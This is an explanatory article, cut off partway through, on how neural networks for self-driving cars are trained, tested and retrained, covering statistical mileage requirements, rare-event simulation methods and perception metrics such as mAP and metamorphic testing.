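# Testing and retraining the neural networks that drive cars

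## How driving networks are built, trained and tested

A self-driving car has to work out what is around it and decide where to go many times a second. Neural networks now do most of this work. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through many examples. A driving network is any neural network that does part or all of the driving task, from recognising a cyclist to choosing a steering angle.

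Engineers test driving networks on recorded drives, in simulators and on roads. When they find a failure, they usually retrain the network on examples of it. Cars that use these networks are already in service, but it isn't fully settled how well this process finds the failures that matter or how often retraining creates new ones. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, reported a total of more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

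### One camera frame, two designs

Suppose a car is driving past a parked van, and its camera captures a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van. In a modular system, separate parts process that frame in turn, roughly as *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes.

Perception first turns the sensor data into a description of the road, the objects on it and the signals. Detection networks mark the van, the pedestrian, the lane lines and any traffic light. The system locates each object in three dimensions by combining the camera's detections with data from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tracking matches the pedestrian across frames to work out her speed and direction. Prediction, often done by another network, estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses the car's path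 and speed, here presumably to brake, or to swing wide if the next lane is free. Control converts the plan into steering and braking commands.

Engineers can inspect the output of every part. If the car did not brake, they can check the logs to see whether the detector missed the pedestrian, the tracker lost her or the planner chose badly. The design is weakest where one part passes its output to the next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a planner may work from a summary that omits useful sensor information, and that developers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with planning. For example, a detector that finds 99 pedestrians in 100 gets the same hit rate whether the one it missed was on a distant pavement or directly in front of the car.

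An end-to-end model takes a camera frame as raw pixels and outputs a path or a steering angle. It is one network or several trained jointly, and no stage has to produce a box labeled "pedestrian". Whatever the model computes about a pedestrian may be in thousands of intermediate numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning.

In practice the designs overlap. Guan and colleagues point out that many current end-to-end models still contain recognisable structure, such as lists of objects or an overhead map of occupied space, and count as end-to-end because training ties all of it to the final driving output. Early models produced a steering angle, while most recent ones produce a path, which engineers can check against the road edge and the other cars before a controller follows it.

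### Learning from human drivers

Most end-to-end models get their skill by imitation learning. Engineers record people driving, then train the network to reproduce what the driver did in each frame. The simplest measure of how far it falls short is the mean squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{y}_i - y_i\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames, $y_i$ is the steering that the human applied in frame $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the steering that the network puts out for the same frame. For a network that produces a path, the squared distances between predicted and recorded points take the place of the squared steering errors. Three frames are enough to see it work, with right turns positive and left turns negative:

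| Frame | Human | Network | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0° | 1° | 1° | 1 |
| Right bend | 10° | 8° | −2° | 4 |
| Left bend | −5° | −9° | −4° | 16 |

The squared errors add up to 21, so $L$ is 7. The training procedure calculates how $L$ would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats this over many batches of frames.

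The formula doesn't measure how dangerous an error is. On the left bend, outputs of −1° and −9° would both have given a loss of 16, although the first runs the car wide and the second cuts the corner, and which one hits something depends on the surroundings. Averaging can also hide a rare, large error. Over 1,000 frames, a network that is exactly right 999 times and wrong by 30° once has a loss of 0.9, which is better than the 1.0 for a network that is wrong by a harmless 1° every time. The recorded drive is also only one acceptable way of driving. If half the drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the lowest squared error could run straight into it. This is one reason newer planners, as Guan and colleagues describe, represent several possible paths and then have to rank them.

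The best-known early example is NVIDIA's steering network. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained it on images from about 72 hours of driving. It had about 250,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. It output the inverse of the turning radius, $1/r$, which passes smoothly through zero when the car goes straight.

Human driving alone was not enough to train the network, because people seldom drift towards the kerb and so seldom show how to get back. The team therefore added images from cameras mounted to the left and right, plus artificially shifted and rotated views, and labelled each with a steering value that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. Much of the early research on testing used this network or close copies of it, along with the steering models that entrants built for a public competition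 run by Udacity, an online-course company.

### What production cars run in 2026

Commercial systems are far larger and mix the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a second, trained with Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a third network that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. A separate onboard layer checks that path. The system is end-to-end in the sense that training signals run through the whole chain, but it also outputs explicit objects and road features that engineers can check.

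Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla replaced its hand-written driving rules with an end-to-end network in 2024, first for city driving and then, at the end of September, for all other driving. NVIDIA sells an end-to-end stack together with a classical one. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, according to NVIDIA, the end-to-end stack does the core driving while the classical safety stack runs in parallel.

The companies disagree publicly about end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. The companies' systems may differ less than their marketing implies. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says that "end-to-end"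 describes how a system is trained, and that such a system can still have modules. For testing, the practical difference is how much anyone can check without driving the car. Waymo's engineers can compare the list of objects from the sensor-fusion network with what was really in the scene. If a model has no such intermediate output, engineers can judge only its driving.

### Training data in place of a specification

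Safety engineers normally start from a written requirement, such as that a car must not unlock its doors above a certain speed. A programmer writes code to meet the requirement, a reviewer can find the lines that implement it, and a tester can try speeds on either side of the limit. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, was developed for this kind of work.

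Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, explained why neural networks do not fit the standard. It assumes a full specification of what each component should do, and a training set is at best a collection of examples. No one could simply write the missing specification, because it would have to define "pedestrian" completely in terms of pixels. Salay and colleagues suggest partial rules, such as filtering out any "pedestrian" taller than nine feet. That rule catches some false alarms but does little to help a network recognise a child behind a pushchair.

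Changes to a network are also harder to contain. When a programmer edits the door-lock function, a reviewer can trace which other parts of the program use it. In a network, the same weights help to process a wet motorway and a sunny car park, so an adjustment made for one can alter behaviour in the other. Salay and colleagues add that retraining an end-to-end network on slightly different data can change its internal structure arbitrarily, and that even the same data may give a different result on a second run. Two such networks may still drive much alike, but an engineer who has studied the insides of the first cannot assume that the findings apply to the second.

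They recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end designs. The industry has largely moved toward such designs anyway, and guidance has had to adapt. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), ISO 26262 and its companion ISO 21448 still do not explicitly mention deep neural networks. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 does address machine learning, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the ISO/PAS 8800 approach as shifting attention from the implementation to the data and tooling. Without a full specification, much of the case for a network's safety has to come from testing.

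### The test ladder

Developers test in stages, each closer to real service and more expensive than the last. Among tests done before road testing, the most important distinction is between open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, which many papers call offline testing, the network receives recorded data, and its output does not change what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, or online testing, the network drives, so each output changes the next input.

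The most basic tests use recorded data, which are real, easy to reuse and identical on every run. But these tests are open-loop, so they cannot show small errors accumulating until the car leaves its lane. Simulation closes the loop by letting the network's actions affect what happens next. Testers can run a scenario (a specified traffic situation with its road, road users, movements and conditions) thousands of times without endangering anybody. The results are only as good as the simulated world, whether people modelled it by hand or networks learned it from recorded drives, as in neural reconstruction and world models.

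Closed-track tests use real tyres, brakes and sensors, but a crew can stage only a limited number of scenarios. The car then drives on public roads with a safety driver, who takes over when something looks wrong. This protects people, but nobody finds out what the car would have done next. The final stage is driverless service inside the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive.

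NVIDIA's 2016 project climbed part of this ladder. Its simulator took recorded video and warped each frame to show roughly what the camera would have captured if the network had been steering. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted one human intervention and put the car back. Bojarski and colleagues charged six seconds for each intervention:

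$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{6 \times \text{interventions}}{\text{elapsed seconds}}\right) \times 100\%$$

With each intervention counted as six seconds of human driving, ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%. On the road, the researchers measured the share of time during which the network steered, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, and reported about 98% for a typical drive in New Jersey. If each intervention also counted as six seconds there, 98% would mean two interventions every ten minutes, which was impressive for a research demonstration in 2016 but far too many for a car with nobody at the wheel.

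Regulators have adopted a similar sequence. The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum approved in June 2026, require manufacturers to show compliance through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Waymo argues that driverless operation, the last step, has no substitute because it reveals situations that don't show up in simulation or under human supervision. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, as few rivals have comparable mileage, but the argument is plausible, at least for situations that a safety driver would have cut short.

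### Find, retrain, retest

Developers can use a failure at any stage of testing to train the next version of the network. They flag the system's mistakes, correct the labels, retrain on the updated data and redeploy, a loop that Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) call the data flywheel in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*.

Suppose a car in service braked too late for the pedestrian behind the van. The event is a failure case if it breaks a stated requirement, such as keeping a minimum distance from people on foot. A person or program has to find it among millions of miles of uneventful driving. Waymo uses a network it calls the Critic to flag poor driving automatically. The developers then need more examples like it. They can search old recordings for people emerging from behind vehicles, or simulate new cases. Waymo also generates better alternative behaviour for the flagged events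 and trains on that. Developers can fine-tune the existing network, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, or retrain from scratch with the new examples included. The new version goes back through simulation and the other tests, and the company releases it if the results satisfy its safety process.

Each pass through this loop raises three questions that are hard to answer for a neural network, although the process resembles ordinary debugging. The first is whether testing found the failure at all. Driving has a long tail of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for a large share of failures. A test programme can run for months without encountering most of them, so a clean result may only mean that the tests didn't cover the situations in which the network fails.

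Even if testers find a failure and developers retrain the network to fix it, the repair may not generalise. The network may have learned to brake only for this pedestrian, beside this van, in this light, when the developers wanted it to brake for people who emerge from behind things. Replaying the original event cannot show which of these the network has learned. Testers need similar cases that the developers kept out of the training data.

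A regression is a case that the old version of a network handled and the new one does not. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old version handles 900 of 1,000 test scenarios and the new version handles 930. The new version may have fixed 50 and broken 20, a negative flip rate of 2%, but the overall score would show only the gain of 30. Checking the borderline cases will not always catch these regressions. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that in extreme cases flips also affect inputs on which the classifier's confidence was high.

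## How much testing a rare failure needs

A driving network that rarely fails will pass most short tests, whether or not it is safe enough. To work out how long a test has to be, suppose that the car fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ failures per mile, and that one failure does not make another more or less likely. The chance of driving $m$ miles without any failure is then

$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-\lambda m}$$

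A car that fails once per million miles therefore has about a 90% chance of getting through a 100,000-mile test without failing. Testers need a distance at which such luck is unlikely, and by convention they accept a 5% chance of it:

$$e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

The test has to cover about three times the average distance between failures, at the failure rate that the testers want to rule out.

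### Deaths, injuries and crashes

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this argument to the record of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 (more exactly 2.996) by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles, according to the same formula extended to allow one failure.

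The 95% confidence means that a car with a higher death rate than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. The probability that the car is safe need not be 95%, because it also depends on how safe there was reason to think the car was before the test.

It takes much longer to show that a car is better than human drivers by a given margin. Here the testers also have to choose the test's power, which is the probability that it will confirm an improvement that is real. Kalra and Paddock calculated both distances for three kinds of event:

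| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no event (95% confidence) | Miles to show a 20% lower rate (95% confidence, 80% power) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test driving alone. Its figures are favourable to developers because they treat the human rate as fixed and known. But the human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

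In 2016 Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles, so the argument looked nearly unanswerable. Waymo has since reported 200 million driverless miles, which is the same order of magnitude as the 275 million in the table. Road mileage can now give some evidence about deaths, provided that miles driven by different versions of the software are counted together.

### Showing that an update worked

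Developers who retrain a network usually want to show that a particular failure has become rarer. Suppose the old version brakes hard for no reason once per million miles, a rate the developers know from long experience, and they believe the new version has halved it.

After 19.5 million miles, the old rate would produce 19.5 such events on average and the halved rate 9.75. If the developers claim success only when they count 12 or fewer, a network that had not improved would pass about 5% of the time, and one with half the old rate would pass about 81% of the time. A noticeably shorter test cannot meet both standards, so testing the update takes roughly 20 million miles.

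The formula that Kalra and Paddock give for such comparisons produces a smaller number. With $\lambda_0$ for the old rate and $\lambda_1$ for the new one, it is

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for 95% confidence and 80% power. For this example it gives 12.4 million miles. But the formula replaces the true distribution of counts with a bell curve, which the report recommends only when testers expect more than 30 failures, and here they expect about six. Counted exactly, a 12.4-million-mile test would miss a real halving more than 40% of the time.

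The distance a fleet must drive in testing grows in proportion to the rarity of the event. If a fleet had the same death rate as human drivers, it would have to cover about 1.8 billion miles to show that an update had halved that rate.

### Why retraining weakens the old record

All these calculations assume the failure rate stays the same throughout the test. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, explain that the usual statistical methods therefore treat any change to a system, or to the way people use it, as invalidating the earlier evidence. Retraining for even a small update can alter a network's behaviour in situations where no change was intended, and the earlier mileage only measures how often the network failed with its old weights.

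Suppose the fleet of 100 cars receives a new network every two months, so that each version drives about 3.7 million miles. Even if a version had no failures, the developers could claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 82 per 100 million miles. That limit is close to the rate of reported injuries for human drivers, and about 75 times their rate of fatal accidents.

Counting all the test miles driven before an update would overstate the evidence for the new version, but discarding them all seems wasteful, since most updates presumably leave most of the driving unchanged. Statisticians have tried to work out how much of the old record a developer can keep.

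### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

The most developed answer uses Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. With so few failures to learn from, the result depends heavily on the starting belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a version called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few defensible beliefs and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

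In their main example, the assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that the car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The method places the other 10% just above the human rate, $p$, where a dangerous car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. It puts the 90% exactly at the target, $\varepsilon$. Each mile without a death then shifts the odds slightly in favour of the safe car:

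$$\text{odds after } n \text{ miles} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$$

The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Solving for $n$ gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in the target, the distance is 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure. The method also requires more miles than the classical calculation once people have died. In an example with 43 deaths, it required 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion.

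So the saving comes from the 90%, and that number seems hard to justify for a neural network alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The separate checking layers in some production cars are candidates, but a layer that depends on the same perception system as the planner will not brake for a pedestrian that system missed.

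For an update, the assessor adds a belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. After 69 million miles without a death on the old version, the new version needs the following distance to support the claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

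At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor started out 90% confident that the old version met a very demanding target but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse.

In this calculation, more clean miles on the old version reduce confidence in the new one beyond a certain point. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe. The assessor has said only that the new version is probably no worse overall, so it could still be worse in the case where the old one was exceptionally safe.

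Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues removed this effect with a stronger assumption, that the new version is very likely to be no worse than the old one, and equally likely however safe the old one was. They argue that this is reasonable if, say, engineers add an independent monitor that can stop the car. Barring design errors, the new system can then fail only where the old one already did. Even so, until the new version has driven some miles, a clean record on the old one, however long, cannot guarantee more confidence in the new version than the assessor already had that it was no worse.

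Retraining does not fit this assumption well, because it can introduce regressions. A developer could instead cite a history in which only one update in 100 had made the cars less safe. But to know whether updates had increased the risk of death, it would have needed to measure the death rate before and after each one, which requires driving the long distances that the method is supposed to avoid.

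In the newest work in this line, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) make a more modest claim about how much evidence carries over. They list retraining among the changes that put past evidence in doubt, but their worked example keeps the software fixed and moves from winter to summer driving in one city, leaving software updates to future work. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked staff at a carmaker for their open questions about testing, and one was how to build safety evidence that stays valid through rapid retraining and over-the-air updates.

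Any of these methods also needs detailed records of the old version. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned path or intervenes. It can fail by braking needlessly or by letting a dangerous path through, and a log that records only "four failures" doesn't show how many were of each kind. They found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

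Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, accept that nobody can prove safety before extensive use. They propose extending service in stages, each supported by the record so far, to limit the total risk while confidence is still low.

### Importance sampling

Simulation can reduce the amount of testing needed, because testers can decide which situations the car meets. If they make dangerous situations more common than they are in traffic, they will see more failures per run. They then have to correct for the added danger to estimate the true failure rate.

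Importance sampling makes this correction with a weight for each run:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the scenario in run $i$, and $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the car failed and 0 if it did not. $f(x_i)$ is the probability of that scenario in real traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the testers drew it. A failure in a scenario that they made 1,000 times more common counts for a thousandth as much.

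Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one scenario in 10,000, the car hits her in 1% of those cases, and it never fails otherwise. The true failure probability is then one in a million per scenario. If the testers put the pedestrian into half of their runs, each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 10,000 runs they would expect 5,000 pedestrians and 50 collisions, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million. With plain sampling, they would need about 50 million runs to see 50 collisions.

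This saving depends on knowing which scenarios are dangerous. Suppose the car also fails to stop for a trailer lying across the road at dusk, which happens in one scenario in a million, and the testers include it no more often than that. The true failure probability is now two in a million. There is a 99% chance that the trailer never appears in the 10,000 runs, so the testers would almost certainly get the same estimate as before, and the spread of their results would not show that it was too low.

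The weights also distinguish this method from searches that look for failures without estimating how common they are. In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) trained a simulated braking controller and looked for ten failures with each of three methods. Plain sampling took 30,298 runs per failure on average, and two guided searches took 24 and 6. The plain sampling result gives a rough estimate of the failure rate, about one in 30,000, while the other two results mainly reflect how good the searches were.

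### Subset simulation

Testers who do not know which situations are dangerous can use subset simulation, which splits a very rare event into a chain of moderately rare ones, each closer to failure. The method needs a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian.

1. Testers draw 1,000 scenarios at their natural frequencies, varying such things as the pedestrian's timing, the car's speed and the light. They run each one and record the smallest gap.
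2. They keep the 100 runs with the smallest gaps. If all of these came within four metres, then about a tenth of ordinary scenarios do so.
3. They make small random changes to those 100 scenarios and run the results. They reject any change that takes the gap back above four metres, and accept the others with probabilities that preserve the natural frequencies among scenarios below that limit. When they reject a change, they count the unchanged scenario again. They continue until they have 1,000 scenarios within four metres.
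4. They keep the closest 100 of these, which may all be within two and a half metres, and repeat the procedure from there.
5. When the gap reaches zero, they multiply the fractions from all the levels together.

Subset simulation can estimate a failure probability of one in a million in six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, since $0.1^6 = 10^{-6}$. With 1,000 independent runs at each level, the squared relative error of one level is $(1-0.1)/(1000 \times 0.1)$, or 0.009. The squared errors of the six levels add up to 0.054, so the relative error of the whole estimate is about 23%. Subset simulation reaches this precision with 6,000 runs, while plain sampling would need nearly 19 million.

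In practice the error is larger than 23%, because the scenarios in step 3 are altered copies of one another and so are not independent. The score can also mislead the search. If the car hits pedestrians mainly because its detector misses dark clothing at night, it may stop comfortably in nearly every run and then fail to brake at all in one. Keeping the runs with the smallest gaps could then steer the search towards high speeds and late braking, and away from dark clothing.

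### Accelerated tests in practice

Measured gains can be far smaller than those in worked examples. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) used recordings of human driving to train a range of models for the surrounding traffic, then searched for combinations of behaviour that led to serious accidents. This produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain sampling, however complex the driving software under test was. That helps, but it would only reduce 19 million runs to roughly one to ten million.

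Later methods gave the surrounding traffic a more active role. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues had applied to safety validation of autonomous vehicles in a 2023 *Nature* paper. The 2024 paper estimated crash rates for three automated vehicles in different test environments and compared how many tests the estimates needed.

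Song and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Ji and others that applies subset simulation to driving. It learns from real traffic how cars follow one another, scores each simulated scenario for risk and works through the levels towards failure. The carmaker's staff said they already used similar techniques. Their main reservation was that a realistic scenario has many variables, and such methods work less well as the number grows.

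### What the estimate depends on

All these estimates depend on a model of how often situations occur. In the van example, suppose the model assumes that pedestrians step out in one scenario in 10,000, but they really do so in one in 1,000. The testers would still see 50 collisions in their 10,000 runs and report a failure probability of one in a million, when the true figure is one in 100,000. More runs would reduce the margin of error around the reported figure without bringing it closer to the true one.

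The car must also fail in the simulator where it would fail on the road. If half of the real failures come from low sun shining into the camera, and the simulator does not reproduce the glare, the estimated failure rate will settle at half the true rate. Salako and Muhammad note that accelerated methods typically require validated simulation models or similarly demanding inputs. They cite *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) as calling for firmer statistical grounds for claims about a simulator's fidelity and for decisions about when to stop testing.

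These methods appeal to developers who retrain often because a test of a few thousand simulated runs can be repeated for every version. But developers can't reuse the old scenarios unchanged. A set that concentrates on the old version's failures will mostly test situations that the developers have just fixed, and will seldom test those where the new version has begun to fail. Vardhan and Sztipanovits ran into a similar problem within a single training run. They trained a second network to predict a controller's failures from those it had made earlier in its training. The quality of the second network's predictions varied widely, because the controller did not improve steadily and its earlier failures became a poor guide to the later ones.

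## Tests on recorded images

Long test drives and validated simulators are expensive, so developers start by testing networks on recordings. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes tests on existing data as the standard step immediately after training. These tests are open-loop, so the next frame comes from the recording, whatever the network outputs.

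### Scoring perception

To test a detector, annotators mark every pedestrian, car and other relevant object in images that the network did not train on. The detector then produces boxes for the same images, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A program matches each real object to at most one box, and counts a box as correct if the box is close enough to its matched object and of the same kind. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found.

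Suppose a set of images contains four pedestrians and the detector produces five boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | No | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | No | 3/5 | 3/4 |

If the car ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.8, precision is 100% and recall is 50%. With a limit of 0.5, both are 75%. Average precision summarises the detector's performance without fixing a limit. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the precision at each correct box, counting zero for each object the detector never found, divided by the number of real objects. Here that gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over the classes of object, and often over several definitions of "close enough".

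Like a simple hit rate, average precision doesn't depend on which pedestrian the detector missed. If a dataset has as many cars as pedestrians, missing a pedestrian ahead and missing an empty parked car lower mAP by about the same amount. False alarms have the same problem. A phantom object directly in front of the car would make it brake unnecessarily, unlike one 30 metres behind. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that a detector that always reports the first scores roughly the same as one that always reports the second.

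### Scoring detections by their effect on the planner

Philion and colleagues proposed to score a detector by how much its mistakes would change the car's plans. They trained a neural planner on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. From the map and the objects of the past two seconds, the planner estimates where the car will be over about the next four, as a probability for each 30-centimetre square of ground. The researchers run it once with the annotators' objects and once with the detector's, and add up the differences:

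$$\text{PKL} = \sum_t \sum_x p_t(x)\,\ln\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the probability of square $x$ at time $t$ when the planner receives the true objects, and $q_t(x)$ is the probability when it receives the detected objects. If the detector makes no mistakes, the score is zero.

In a simple example, the planner has only two options at a single moment, stopping and driving on. When a pedestrian is detected, it gives 90% to stopping and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses her and the two probabilities swap, the score is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\frac{1}{9}$, or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car well away from the path, and the probability of stopping falls only from 90% to 89%, the score is about 0.0005.

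The researchers deleted five vehicles from each scene and compared PKL with the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and heading. PKL penalised the loss of close or fast vehicles more heavily, while the nuScenes score hardly depended on which vehicles were missing. When people judged scenes on which PKL and standard scores disagreed, they agreed with PKL 79% of the time.

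The drawback is that the score now depends on the planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) argues that the score may change drastically if the planner is replaced or trained on different data. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which also evaluates perception through a planner, acknowledges that scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

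Planner-based scores may also not predict driving quality any better than mAP does. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared detectors by how well a car drove with them in closed-loop tests. A planner-based score had a correlation of 0.78 with driving quality, and scores based on mAP correlated more strongly still. The experiments used only one planner, but the result is plausible because a detector that misses fewer objects overall will usually miss fewer important ones. mAP can therefore rank detectors well, but it is much less useful to a developer who has retrained a detector on pedestrians beside vans and wants to know whether it still misses such pedestrians.

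A simpler remedy is to change what counts as a correct detection. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) leaves out hidden objects and those that hardly affect the car's plans. It then rejects any detection that overstates the distance to an object's nearest surface by more than half a metre, because the car might leave too little room.

### Testing without a correct answer

All these scores depend on labels, but there is often no single correct steering angle to use as a label. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing a program's outputs on related inputs. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 40° can still check that a program gives the same answer for 140°. Similarly, a tester can add rain or fog to a recorded frame and require the steering angle to stay nearly the same. If it changes from 2° left to 15° right, the tester can tell that at least one of the outputs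 is wrong without knowing which.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built this idea into a tool called DeepTest and tried it on Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, the steering networks that had finished second, third and sixth in the Udacity competition. DeepTest could change a frame's brightness or contrast; blur, shift, scale, shear or rotate it; or add fog or rain with image-editing filters.

Requiring exactly the same angle would have produced a flood of false alarms, so the team allowed some error:

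$$(\theta'_i - \theta_i)^2 \le \lambda \times \text{MSE}$$

Here $\theta'_i$ is the network's angle for the altered frame, $\theta_i$ is the angle that the human driver applied in the original, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered frames. In practice, then, DeepTest did use an answer, but one that came free with the recording. The team chose the tolerance $\lambda$, and the number of reported errors depended heavily on it:

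| $\lambda$ | Fog | Rain | Simple alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 23,391 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 | 330 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 | 3 |

The team settled on 5, which lets the error on an altered frame reach about 2.2 times the network's typical error. The size of this tolerance in degrees is unclear. Tian and colleagues divide all angles by 25° and give Chauffeur's MSE as 0.06, which would mean a typical error of about 6° and a tolerance of nearly 14°. Ul Haq and colleagues give the competition's figure for Chauffeur as 0.058 but describe it as the square root of the MSE, which would mean a typical error of about 1.5° and a tolerance of about 3°.

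DeepTest reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours, including 820 from combined alterations. The paper's summary of this result puts the figure more cautiously at "more than 1,000". The researchers checked the errors by hand and judged 130, or about 2%, to be false alarms, though they admit such judgements are subjective.

There were probably far fewer separate faults than reports. Rambo in artificial fog accounts for 4,112 of the reports, or almost two-thirds. Neighbouring frames of a video are also nearly identical, so one weakness can produce hundreds of reports.

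The team left out simple alterations that changed a network's average error by more than a set amount, because some, such as strong rotations, change the correct steering angle. But the same rule would leave out a modest change in brightness if it made the network fail on most frames. The researchers acknowledge that the filters do not reproduce real weather exactly, and engineers in industry have doubts about such pixel-level changes.

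### DeepXplore and neuron coverage

An earlier tool, DeepXplore by Pei and others, compared several networks built for the same job. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) says that the tool generates images that make the networks produce different outputs. If two steer left and the third steers right, something is presumably wrong, and again nobody has to supply the correct angle. This method cannot find a mistake that all the networks make, and networks trained on the same recordings may well make the same mistakes.

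DeepXplore also tried to maximize neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons (its small computing units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test image. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where tests that never run half of a program's code cannot find the bugs in that half.

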